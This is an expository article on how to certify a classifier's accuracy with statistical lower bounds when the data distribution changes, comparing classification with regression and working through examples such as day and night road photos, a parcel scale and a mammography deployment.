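# Certifying a Classifier's Accuracy When the Data Change

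## What is an accuracy certificate, and why does a change in the data undo it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes from a fixed list, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or mammograms into those that call for further examination and those that do not. Most classifiers now in use learned from examples that people had labelled. A classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly, and its error is the remaining share, so an accuracy of 95% means an error of 5%. Regression is the related task of predicting a quantity, such as a price or a temperature. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) defines a task as classification if the set of possible labels is finite or countable, and as regression if the set is larger.

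A classifier's accuracy depends on the population it is measured on. A population is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and which label goes with it. Developers draw their training data, and usually their test data, from the source distribution P. When the classifier is in use, its data come from the target distribution Q. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

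Suppose that developers keep 1,000 labelled images out of training and find that the classifier gets 950 of them right. The resulting figure of 95% is an estimate of the accuracy on P, with no promise about how wrong it may be. A certificate is a lower bound on accuracy that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. From the same 1,000 images, the developers can certify with 95% confidence that accuracy on P is at least 93.7%. Engineers and regulators use "certification" in an older sense, for a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition. A statistical certificate is only a calculation from test data, though it could serve as evidence in such a procedure.

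### From a test score to a guarantee

A classifier that scores 950 out of 1,000 may have a true accuracy somewhat below 95%, because a slightly worse classifier will sometimes score that well by chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 94% would get 950 or more right in about one test out of ten, and one with a true accuracy of 93% would do so in about six tests out of a thousand. The accuracy at which the chance is exactly 5% lies between these two, and it is the bound given by Clopper and Pearson's exact binomial method of 1934.

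*Available Guardrails* (2026) states the method in terms of errors. With E errors among n test examples, the upper bound on the error rate is the number u that solves

P(Bin(n, u) ≤ E) = γ,

where Bin(n, u) is the number of errors in n independent trials that each go wrong with probability u, and γ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. For 50 errors in 1,000 trials and γ = 0.05, the solution is u = 6.29%, hence the floor of 93.7% on accuracy. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, writes the same bound as a quantile of a Beta distribution, a form that standard statistical software can evaluate in one line.

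Hoeffding's inequality is a cruder route that needs no software. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). *COIN* (2025) turns this into a one-sided bound by setting the expression equal to the accepted failure chance δ and solving for t:

t = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0387, so the certified accuracy is 95% minus 3.9 points, or 91.1%. This is 2.6 points lower than the exact method gives for the same test.

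The difference comes from the spread of the data. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every variable between 0 and 1, including a fair coin, whose standard deviation is 0.5. The errors of a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95), about 0.22. An approximation in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses this spread directly. It adds 1.645 × 0.22/√1,000 to the observed error and gets 6.1%, close to the exact 6.3%. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the exact method never gives a worse bound than Hoeffding's, because Hoeffding's formula is an upper bound on the probability that the exact method computes.

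The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If many teams each tested this classifier on a fresh sample from P, at most one in twenty would compute a floor above the true accuracy. A buyer who demands proof of 94% accuracy would have to turn the classifier down for now, even though it scored 95% on the test. Gogulapati insists on distinguishing the target someone sets, the bound the data support, and the rate observed on one finite sample.

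The guarantee holds only if the test examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same population and nobody has used the test labels to choose the classifier. Many candidates can still be compared on one test set if the allowed chance of failure is divided among them. Gogulapati compared 315 decision rules and gave each a 315th of the 5% failure chance; at that level, 950 right out of 1,000 would certify an accuracy of only about 92%. Independence is easy to lose by accident. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a screening system whose data were split by image, so pictures of one patient could land in both the training set and the test set. When the data were split by patient in a follow-up experiment, the macro-F1 score, a per-class measure that counts both missed and false detections, fell from 0.931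 to 0.623. A certificate from the original split would not have been valid even for P.

### Day and night

The demand that future inputs come from the population of the test is the one that deployment breaks. Take a classifier of road photographs that is right on 98% of day images and on 70% of night images. The developers collected 90% of their photographs by day, so the accuracy on P is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

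A customer then installs the classifier where half of the photographs come in after dark:

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%.

The classifier is unchanged and performs as before on any given photograph. If a fraction q of the photographs are taken at night, its accuracy is 98 − 28q percent, so each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of night photographs lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

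Suppose the test of 950 right out of 1,000 came from the developers' P. The floor of 93.7% then holds for P, where the true accuracy is about a point and a half higher. The floor becomes false once the night share passes about 15%, and at the customer's site it is almost ten points above the true accuracy. The 5% allowance for failure doesn't account for this change, because it covers only the chance of an unlucky sample from P.

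A larger test does not help either. With 95,200 correct out of 100,000, the exact method certifies about 95.1%, and a night share of 10.4% is enough to make that false. More data from P bring the bound closer to the accuracy on P, which shrinks the gap that had happened to cover small shifts.

A change in the data can also change which classifier is more accurate. A rival that is right on 95% of day images and 90% of night images scores 94.5% on the developers' mix, which is lower than the original classifier's score. On the customer's mix, the rival scores 92.5% and beats the original by more than eight points. Jarvis (2026), in *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, reports such reversals from research at MIT. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says there that the model with the best average can be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new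 setting.

In the road example the repair is easy, because anyone can tell day from night and somebody has measured both accuracies. The conditions that affect a real classifier's accuracy are rarely so easy to see, and few developers know all of them in advance.

### Three ways for the data to change

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, while the chance of each label given an input stays the same. In the road example, more of the photographs are dark, but the correct label for a photograph of a truck is still "truck". If a(x) is the chance that the classifier's label for input x is right, then a(x) is the same under P and Q, and the accuracy under Q is the average of a(x) over inputs drawn from Q.

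Label shift occurs when the classes become more or less frequent but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a flu wave might triple the share of infected patients in a waiting room without changing what an infected patient looks like. The classifier still gets the same share of each class right, but its overall accuracy can change. If it recognises 80% of infected patients and 97% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 95.3% when 10% of patients are infected and 91.9% when 30% are.

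Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as when the users of a mail filter begin to treat as spam a newsletter they used to want. The emails may be identical to last year's, but the filter's old answers to them are now wrong. Nothing the developers measured on P has to still hold. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), an account of how the Mayo Clinic monitors its radiology software, lists this danger as concept drift, separately from data drift such as new scanners and imaging protocols.

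Real changes in data seldom involve only one kind of shift. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, researchers tested a skin-lesion classifier on a new collection that included smartphone photographs. The most common diagnosis in that collection was a type of skin cancer, whereas the source data had consisted mainly of moles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, fell by 14.6 points, and the researchers did not attribute the drop to the cameras alone. Tasche studies a family of shifts that includes such combinations, in which a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other.

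### Certificates about a single input

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "certificate" for a different kind of guarantee. An adversarial-robustness certificate, meant for tampering, guarantees that no alteration of a particular image below a stated size, such as a few grey levels in every pixel, will change the label the classifier gives it. The certificate can be valid even if that label is wrong, because it guarantees only that the label is stable.

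A guarantee for a single image is also of little use against the shifts above, because it covers changes of only a few grey levels, and a night photograph differs greatly from a day photograph in nearly every pixel. Researchers sometimes report the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and provably stable, which they call certified accuracy. This share is measured on a sample from P, so a new mix of inputs can change it just as it changes ordinary accuracy. From here on, "certificate" means a bound for a population, which allows the classifier to fail on any single image as long as failures stay rare overall.

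### Accuracy lost in use

Researchers have known for years that classifiers often score lower on new data than on their original test sets. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, as faithfully as they could. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the copy, according to the summary in *Landmark Recognition Beyond Curated Benchmarks*. Losses can be far larger when the collections are less similar. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* reports that a recent classifier got 99.73% right on photographs taken under controlled conditions and 32.05% on field photographs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning systems in radiology, which found that 81% were less accurate on outside data.

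All of these are comparisons between datasets. Evidence from systems in use is scarcer, and some of the most detailed comes from breast screening in the British National Health Service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The system scores each case and uses a threshold on that score to choose which women it would recall for further examination. On the old records it recalled 6.5% of the women and correctly cleared about 94% of those without cancer.

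The team then set a threshold for each of two London services from historical data and ran the system at their 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting its output affect any patient's care. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of the women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women over the whole trial, so even if the system had recalled every woman with cancer, more than 10% of women would have had a false alarm, compared with about 6% on the old records. The comparison is rough, because the older figure pools five services and the trial was too small to test for significance, but a near doubling of false alarms in 3,678 cases is hard to attribute to chance.

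The system still told cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random cancer case scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.98 for individual breasts both on the old records and in the live run. But the threshold no longer fitted the live data. Kelly and colleagues trace the change to several sources, including newer scanners and a different mix of cases. The scanner effect was already visible in the old records, where the system recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

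*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, argues that a held-out test is a sound way to estimate performance under similar conditions, but that clinical deployment rarely preserves those conditions. In London, the thresholds were based on data from eight years before the live run. The team had to choose new thresholds using data from the sites themselves, which lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The 10% rate, at the second service, was still more than twice that of the human first reader.

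## Has classification been studied less than regression?

One claim in the literature is that guarantees under changed data have been studied less for classification than for regression. The claim goes back to *SafeML* (Aslansefat and colleagues, 2020), which proposed monitoring a classifier in use by measuring the statistical distance between its training data and the data it currently receives. The paper reported finding no earlier publications on the safety, security and accuracy of classification that used statistical measures of difference. The first of the few works it listed for comparison was a method for regression, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE).

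The original claim is much narrower than the general one. It covers a single family of tools and is based on what Aslansefat and colleagues found in the literature. They did not count papers on regression or argue that regression was further along. At least two of the other works they list are about classifiers, one on the uncertainty of Bayesian networks and one on the confidence of deep networks. They also noted that nothing prevents using their own method for regression.

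Even the narrow claim has exceptions. Six months before SafeML appeared, *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) predicted how much performance language models lose when the kind of text changes, without using any labels from the new text. One of the tasks was sentiment classification, which sorts texts by whether they express approval or disapproval. One of the paper's three families of methods uses the H-divergence, which measures how easily a classifier can tell examples from two populations apart.

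The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Cieslak and Chawla warned in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance* that the usual held-out tests predict performance poorly once the data change. In *A framework for monitoring classifiers' performance* (2009), Chawla called it critical to identify divergence between distributions to find the points at which a classifier will fail. One could defend the SafeML claim by counting only papers that treat safety, security and accuracy together, but we would then learn little from it about how well researchers understood accuracy.

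### How RUE works

The comparison with regression relies on RUE, which Schulam and Saria (2019) designed in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* to check individual predictions of an already trained model. RUE estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on a different sample from the same population.

The bootstrap, a standard statistical procedure, directly measures how much a model's predictions vary with its training data. From n training examples, one draws n at random with replacement, so some are repeated and others are left out. One then trains the model from scratch on this new set, repeats the process many times, and compares the predictions. Training a large model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so RUE replaces the retraining with a calculation.

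A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and training looks for values that make the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, small. Write θ̂ for the values at the end of training. RUE proceeds as follows:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of its loss, which is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss on that example rises as each parameter increases. The n gradients form the columns of a matrix L.
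2. Compute the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the total loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. Where the curve is steep, the training data determine the parameters closely, and where it is flat they leave room for other values. If necessary, add a small constant to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse.
3. Multiply to get A = H⁻¹L. Apart from the sign, column i of A is roughly the distance the parameters would move if example i counted one extra time.
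4. Draw a bootstrap sample and let w be the list of how often each example came up. The approximate parameters of the refitted model are

θ* = θ̂ − A(w − 1),

where 1 is a list of ones, because each example counted once in the original training.

5. Repeat the draw many times, make a prediction for the input with each θ*, and take the standard deviation of these predictions as the uncertainty score.

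A tiny model makes the formula concrete. Suppose that a model predicts the same price for every flat, namely the average of three flats that sold for 200,000, 400,000 and 900,000 euros. Its prediction is 500,000. If the loss is half the squared error, the three gradients, in thousands, are 300, 100 and −400, and the Hessian is 3. Now suppose that a draw leaves out the cheapest flat and includes the dearest one twice. The formula gives

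500 − (−300 + 0 − 400)/3 = 733,

which is exactly the average of 400, 900 and 900. For a neural network the result is only an approximation, because the formula treats the effect of the weights on the parameters as a straight line.

### Is RUE limited to regression, and does it guarantee anything?

Schulam and Saria presented their method, RUE, for real-valued outputs, and all eight of their test datasets are regression problems, such as predicting house prices, concrete strength and yacht resistance. But the steps above need only a smooth loss and a model that can make predictions. Their theory covers any loss from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the usual loss for two-class classifiers. One could therefore apply RUE to the scores from which a classifier chooses its label.

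RUE also doesn't guarantee any probability that a prediction with a low uncertainty score is close to the true value. The experiments tested whether wrong predictions received higher uncertainty scores, counting a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a set tolerance. RUE did better than three alternatives on most datasets and at most tolerances. On the power-plant data, however, the area under the curve stayed below 0.56 for all four methods, and random scores would get 0.5.

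These experiments also did not involve changed data. Schulam and Saria repeatedly split each dataset into training and test parts, so both came from the same source. The experiments therefore do not support the SafeML paper's description of RUE as a way to ensure the reliability of regression when field data differ from training data.

The mathematics shows where the limit lies. For large n, the square of the score for an input x is approximately

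Σᵢ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the model's error on training example i, and k measures how similar x is to that example, using the model's own gradients. The score is high if the model made large errors on similar training examples. It can also rise for inputs in regions where the training data were thin, so RUE may react to some covariate shifts. But every error in the sum comes from the source distribution P. If house prices fall by a third after training, a house with the same description gets the same score as before, while the error of its predicted price grows.

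The SafeML paper discusses one classification method alongside one regression method, RUE, and neither has a proven accuracy bound for changed data. RUE is therefore weak evidence that regression had a guarantee that classification lacked.

### Research attention by area

Evidence from several research areas suggests that classification has been studied more than regression, though no single count settles the question. Domain adaptation studies how to make a model trained on P work on a different population Q. Its founding theory, by Ben-David and colleagues, dealt with two-class classifiers, and extensions to regression followed. Tasche reports that research on combinations of label shift and covariate shift has mostly been confined to labels from a fixed list, and he extends the results to regression. Such labels are attractive partly for a practical reason: in earlier work, he could derive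 more detailed formulas for them than he can for labels in general.

Work on estimating performance without new labels also leans toward classification. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote that the problem had received relatively limited attention overall. Their method, SEES, handles classification. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) listed among its advantages over SEES that it is not limited to classification, which suggests that regression was not already well served. Within two months of SafeML's appearance, *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) took a similar approach, using distances between datasets to predict the accuracy of image classifiers.

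SafeML also went from classification to regression. Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, noted that the first version handled only tabular data and classification, and they adapted it to forecasts of share prices. For Google's shares, the forecast error rose from 25 to 1,287 as the distance from the training data rose from 635 to 2,431. They fitted the curve relating error to distance on segments of the same validation series, so the agreement is weaker evidence about new data than it seems. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists this extension among SafeML's later developments and adds that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning, now cites the method.

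The imbalance is clearest in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag inputs unlike the training data. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) say it has been studied extensively for image classification but is "severely underexplored" for regression, although regression accounts for most learning tasks in scientific computing. Such claims warrant some caution because authors have a reason to call their own subject neglected, as Aslansefat and colleagues did for classification and Raonic and colleagues did for regression.

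Testing existing detectors on regression provides better evidence. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied 15 detectors to networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. Earlier work had tested these detectors almost exclusively on image classification. The team trained each network without one group of materials, such as the nitrides or the cubic crystals, and checked whether the detectors would flag that group. The best detector had a mean area under the curve of 0.531, little better than guessing. One of the 15 relied partly on a classifier's class scores, and the team had to leave that part out because a regression network produces no class scores.

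These results do not prove that regression itself is the obstacle. Yu and colleagues did not test classifiers on the same materials, so the type of data or network may be partly responsible. They also trained probes on the correct answers to see how much information the networks contained about the missing group. Even these probes averaged only about 0.54. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's errors on the missing group were no larger than on familiar materials, so a warning would have been of little use.

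Regression does lead in some areas. One is the estimation of noise in the data, where Tambon and colleagues describe a widely used technique that began with regression. The network outputs both a prediction f(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and training minimises the average of

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x).

A large σ(x) reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the logarithm increases the loss if the reported uncertainty is large everywhere. Researchers later adapted this loss to classification, where it provides an estimate of uncertainty but no guarantee.

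Textbook linear regression has also long offered prediction intervals, which are ranges that contain the next observation with a stated probability, provided that the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread and nothing else changes. Regression also has a natural lead in control engineering, because learned models there typically predict continuous quantities, such as a vehicle's position a moment from now. Tambon and colleagues describe a controller designed for the worst data distribution within a given distance of the training distribution, but they describe the same idea for supervised learning in general, so it is not specific to regression.

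### Many papers, few usable guarantees

Classification has probably not been studied less than regression. In most areas where the two can be compared, classification came first or received more attention. Both tasks, however, have few usable guarantees, meaning bounds that are tight enough to inform a decision and rest on assumptions a developer can defend.

For their review, Tambon and colleagues searched seven databases for work on certifying machine learning in safety-critical systems, especially in transport, and reduced 13,464 results to 217 papers. The search covered January 2015 to September 2020, so the review describes the field at about the time of the SafeML paper. Robustness and verification were the most popular subjects, and the most common datasets were labelled images such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, which are standard tests for classifiers. Only 14 of the 217 papers proposed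 a way to certify a system directly. The reviewers concluded that machine learning did not yet have a certification method in the engineers' sense.

The 14 papers are about third-party assurance, so a count of statistical bounds on accuracy under changed data would give a different number. The review also excluded methods that apply only outside transport, such as in medicine. Still, it shows that a large literature on safety can contain few complete methods for obtaining an assurance.

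A paper with "certificate" in its title is not necessarily one of the exceptions. Raonic and colleagues compute their certificate from the estimated probability of an input together with the model's prediction for it. In their tests, low values went with large errors. They treat an input as suspicious when its value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training data, 32 examples in one experiment. But they derive the link between probability and error from a heuristic calculation and warn that it may not hold exactly. Their certificate is a reliability score for a single prediction, like RUE's, and has no stated confidence level.

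*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that methods for estimating performance on unlabelled data have mainly been studied under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In the examples Chen and colleagues give, one method requires the user to specify roughly which features have shifted, another requires the class frequencies in the new data, and a third requires access to the model's internals.

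More research cannot remove the need for assumptions altogether. Garg and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose a hospital has labelled data from last year but only unlabelled data from this year, and knows that either covariate shift or label shift has occurred. A method that reliably estimates the error under covariate shift will get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa, so the hospital has to find out which shift occurred before it can trust either estimate.

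## Why does a guarantee for regression not carry over to classification?

In regression, a natural assumption for relating new data to old is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar outputs. For example, a flat of 61 square metres costs about as much as one of 60 in the same building. Class labels are not smooth because they change abruptly at the boundary between classes, so the simplest guarantee for regression does not apply to classification.

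### What smoothness buys in regression

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The constant is a speed limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose that the true function f has the constant L_f and the model g has the constant L_g. Take a new input x and a training input x̄, for which the true output is known. The error at x splits into three parts:

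f(x) − g(x) = [f(x̄) − g(x̄)] + [f(x) − f(x̄)] − [g(x) − g(x̄)].

The first bracket is the error at the training point. The other two are at most L_f and L_g times the distance, so

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x̄) − g(x̄)| + (L_f + L_g)·‖x − x̄‖.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use this bound to plan robot movements. They replace L_f + L_g with the Lipschitz constant of f − g, which is often much smaller because a good model rises and falls with the true function. In their one-dimensional example, the largest training error is 0.116, every point of the domain is within 0.363 of a training point, and the constant is 0.192. The error anywhere in the domain is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 = 0.186. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) computes the bound from every training point and keeps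 the smallest result, since a distant point with a small error can give a tighter bound than the nearest one.

The bound holds at each point in the domain and its formula doesn't include P or Q, so the average error is at most 0.186 for any mix of inputs from the domain. The bound can fail if covariate shift brings in inputs from outside the domain, or if concept shift changes f.

The weak point is the constant that bounds the function's slope. We can't determine it with certainty from a finite sample, because the function could climb steeply between two training points. Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of input pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit an extreme value distribution to these maximum slopes. The upper end of the fitted distribution, plus an allowance for the uncertainty of the fit, exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, though strictly only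 as the batches become infinitely large. The method also needs noise-free measurements, because two different outputs at the same input would imply an infinite slope.

Gaussian processes can handle noise. A Gaussian process is a regression model that gives, for each input x, a prediction ν(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger far from the training data. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

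|f(x) − ν(x)| ≤ √β·σ(x) + γ for all x in the domain at once.

The regression guarantee bounds the error at every point of a grid with spacing τ over the domain. At each point the bound is √β standard deviations, where β = 2 ln(M/δ) and M is the number of grid points needed. Smoothness limits the error between grid points, which adds a term γ that shrinks with the spacing. In one simulation, the domain is a rectangle ten units long, τ is 10⁻⁸ and δ is 0.01. M is then about 10¹⁸, so √β is about 9.6, whereas 2.6 standard deviations would give the same confidence for a single input. The bound is wide but still usable. In a simulation with 81 training points, it gave a region that a two-jointed robot arm would not leave once it had settled into its movement.

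The bound assumes that f is a typical draw from the Gaussian process. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues instead assume a known limit on a norm that measures the complexity of f, and they extend such bounds to several kinds of non-Gaussian noise. Control engineers continue to use Gaussian process bounds of this type, for example in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026).

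### Labels jump

Suppose a courier charges extra for parcels of 0.5 kg or more, and the courier's scale reads 0.02 kg too low. As a regression model, the scale has an error of 0.02 kg whatever parcels arrive. The courier also uses it as a classifier, labelling a parcel "heavy" if the reading is 0.5 kg or more and "light" otherwise. If every parcel weighs 0.49 kg, the scale reads 0.47 kg and every label is right, but if every parcel weighs 0.51 kg, the scale reads 0.49 kg and every label is wrong. A 0.02 kg change in the parcels' weight therefore lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%, while the regression error stays at 0.02 kg.

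This is a pure covariate shift, because the rule that turns a weight into a correct label has not changed. The Lipschitz argument fails because no finite constant is large enough for every pair of weights. The classification error is 0 at 0.49 kg and 1 at 0.51 kg, so the constant must be at least 1/0.02 = 50. For parcels of 0.499 and 0.501 kg, it must be at least 500, and it grows without limit for pairs that are closer still.

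Accuracy can collapse even if no correct label changes. Suppose the scale reads 0.02 kg too high and every parcel's true weight rises from 0.47 to 0.49 kg. The parcels are still light, but the reading rises from 0.49 to 0.51 kg, so the classifier now labels them all heavy. They have crossed the classifier's boundary rather than the true one, which they crossed in the earlier case.

A regression target can jump too. Postage in euros jumps at 0.5 kg, just as the label does, so a model that predicts postage has no Lipschitz guarantee across that limit. But many physical quantities change gradually, whereas a label that varies over a continuous range of inputs must jump somewhere in that range.

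### The Wasserstein bound

The Lipschitz argument also works for whole populations. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn P into Q. In both parcel examples it is 0.02 kg, if one counts only the weights. If the loss at a data point is Lipschitz with constant L, then

|average loss under Q − average loss under P| ≤ L·W(P, Q).

The proof pairs each data point from P with the place it ends up when the data are moved by the smallest average distance. Within each pair, the loss differs by at most L times the distance, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. The bound does not cover the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, because that error has no finite L.

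Using a smooth loss computed from the classifier's scores does not help if the true labels jump. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) state the bound for covariate shift, with L equal to the constant of the loss times the constant of the model. But their proof uses the same label probabilities at two different inputs, which covariate shift does not ensure. For example, suppose a model gives every parcel the score 0, the labels are 0 for light and 1 for heavy, and the loss is the distance between score and label. The model's constant is 0, so the bound would rule out any change in the loss. But when the parcels go from 0.49 to 0.51 kg, the loss goes from 0 to 1.

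*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) avoids this mistake by including the label in the distance. If the loss has Lipschitz constant ρ and the model has Lipschitz constant R, the increase in loss is at most ρ√(R² + 1)·W(P, Q). But changing the label from 0 to 1 now adds a distance of 1, so the 0.02 kg shift measures just over 1. The bound is true but vacuous because it allows the loss to rise from 0 to 1.

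A smooth loss can also be lower for the less accurate classifier. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the model gives the correct class the probability p. With ten classes, a classifier that gives the correct class slightly more than 10% and every other class slightly less is always right, and its loss is about ln 10 = 2.30. A classifier that gives the correct class just under 50% and a single rival just over 50% is always wrong, but its loss is about ln 2 = 0.69. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals can occur for shifts of every size, with cross-entropy and with several other common losses. Every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so the error is at most the average loss divided by 0.69, but this bound is about 332% for the classifier that is always right.

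### Two repairs

One repair is to assume a margin, meaning that the classifier is right by a comfortable distance on most of the data. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others, so that m is positive when the classifier is right. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) uses a loss that is 1 when m is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as m rises to a chosen value γ, and stays at 0 from there on. This margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, and its slope is at most 1/γ. If m changes with the input at a rate of at most K, and the shift moves inputs without changing their labels, then

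error under Q ≤ average margin loss under P + (K/γ)·W(P, Q).

For the scale, m is the distance of the reading from 0.5 kg on the correct side, and K is 1. If every reading under P is at least 0.1 kg on the correct side, setting γ to 0.1 makes the average margin loss under P zero. A shift of 0.02 kg can then cause an error of at most 0.02/0.1 = 20%. The bound isn't zero because 0.02 kg is an average, so the readings for one parcel in five could shift by 0.1 kg while the others stay the same. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that protecting a classifier against the worst shift of a given size reduces to a problem about these distances to misclassification, and relate it to maximum-margin classifiers.

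An image classifier can lose most of its accuracy under a very small shift. Le and colleagues took a network that gets 84.59% of the CIFAR-10 test images right and searched for the most harmful shift that keeps the labels. They measured the distance between two images by the pixel that changes most, and allowed an average distance of 8/255 of the brightness range. Accuracy fell to 12.89%, and the true worst case may be lower because their search may not have found the most harmful shift. When they limited every image's change to 8/255, the lowest accuracy they found was 55.54%. The worst shift is unlikely to occur naturally, but a guarantee based only on distance has to allow for it.

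The margin bound also needs the Lipschitz constant K, and *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) notes that such constants become extremely large for deep networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) replaces the constant with measurements. Kalita and Singh record how far the scores of unlabelled images move under six mild alterations, such as blur and a small rotation. They certify a new image if nearly all of the recorded movements are too small to overturn its top score's lead. In all 84 runs, the share of images that were certified but still changed label stayed within the chosen limit. On retinal scans, however, many of the networks' wrong predictions were stable. Kalita and Singh also warn that the recorded movements may be too small once the data change.

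The other repair is to smooth the classifier itself. Kumar and colleagues add random noise to each input and classify the noisy version. Accuracy at an input is then the chance that its noisy version gets the right label, and this chance changes gradually even if the original classifier jumps. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it changes by at most

erf( d / (2√2·σ) )

between two inputs that are a distance d apart and have the same label, where erf is the standard error function. Take the scale that reads too high and add noise with σ = 0.1 kg to each reading. For d = 0.02 kg the formula gives 8 percentage points. The smoothed classifier is right on 54% of the parcels of 0.47 kg and on 46% of those of 0.49 kg, so the bound holds exactly. Accuracy no longer collapses from 100% to 0%, but only because the noise had already reduced it to about half. Far from the boundary the noise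 does little harm: at 0.2 kg, the smoothed classifier is right 99.7% of the time. Certificates built on smoothing extend this reasoning from pairs of inputs to whole populations.

Both repairs, the margin and the noise in the scale, soften the classifier's boundary but leave the true one unchanged. If the parcels go from 0.49 to 0.51 kg, their correct label still changes. Le and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues exclude this problem by treating a change of label as an infinite distance. Developers can do the same when the change in the data doesn't affect the correct label, as when photographs of trucks get darker, but not when it may, as when parcels get heavier.

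### Where classification is easier

The 0-1 error has one advantage over most regression losses, which is that it can never exceed 1. This gives a guarantee that needs no smoothness at all. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. Let A be the event that the classifier is right, that is, the set of all pairs of input and label for which its answer matches the label. The accuracy is P(A) under P and Q(A) under Q. Since A is one of the events over which TV takes the largest difference,

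|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This proof holds for every classifier, however irregular, and for every kind of shift, as long as the distance is measured on inputs and labels together. Under covariate shift, measuring it on the inputs alone is enough, because the labels follow the same rule in both populations. The smoothing bound uses the same inequality, which Kumar and colleagues apply to the noise distributions around two inputs.

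In the road example, the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, while photographs of each kind look the same as before. The event whose probability changes most is "taken at night", so the distance is 0.4. The classifier's accuracy on the developers' mix was 95.2%, which guarantees at least 55.2% at the customer's site. The actual accuracy there was 84%. If the developers know only the certified floor of 93.7% from their 1,000 test images, they can certify 53.7% at the same 95% confidence, provided they can justify the 0.4.

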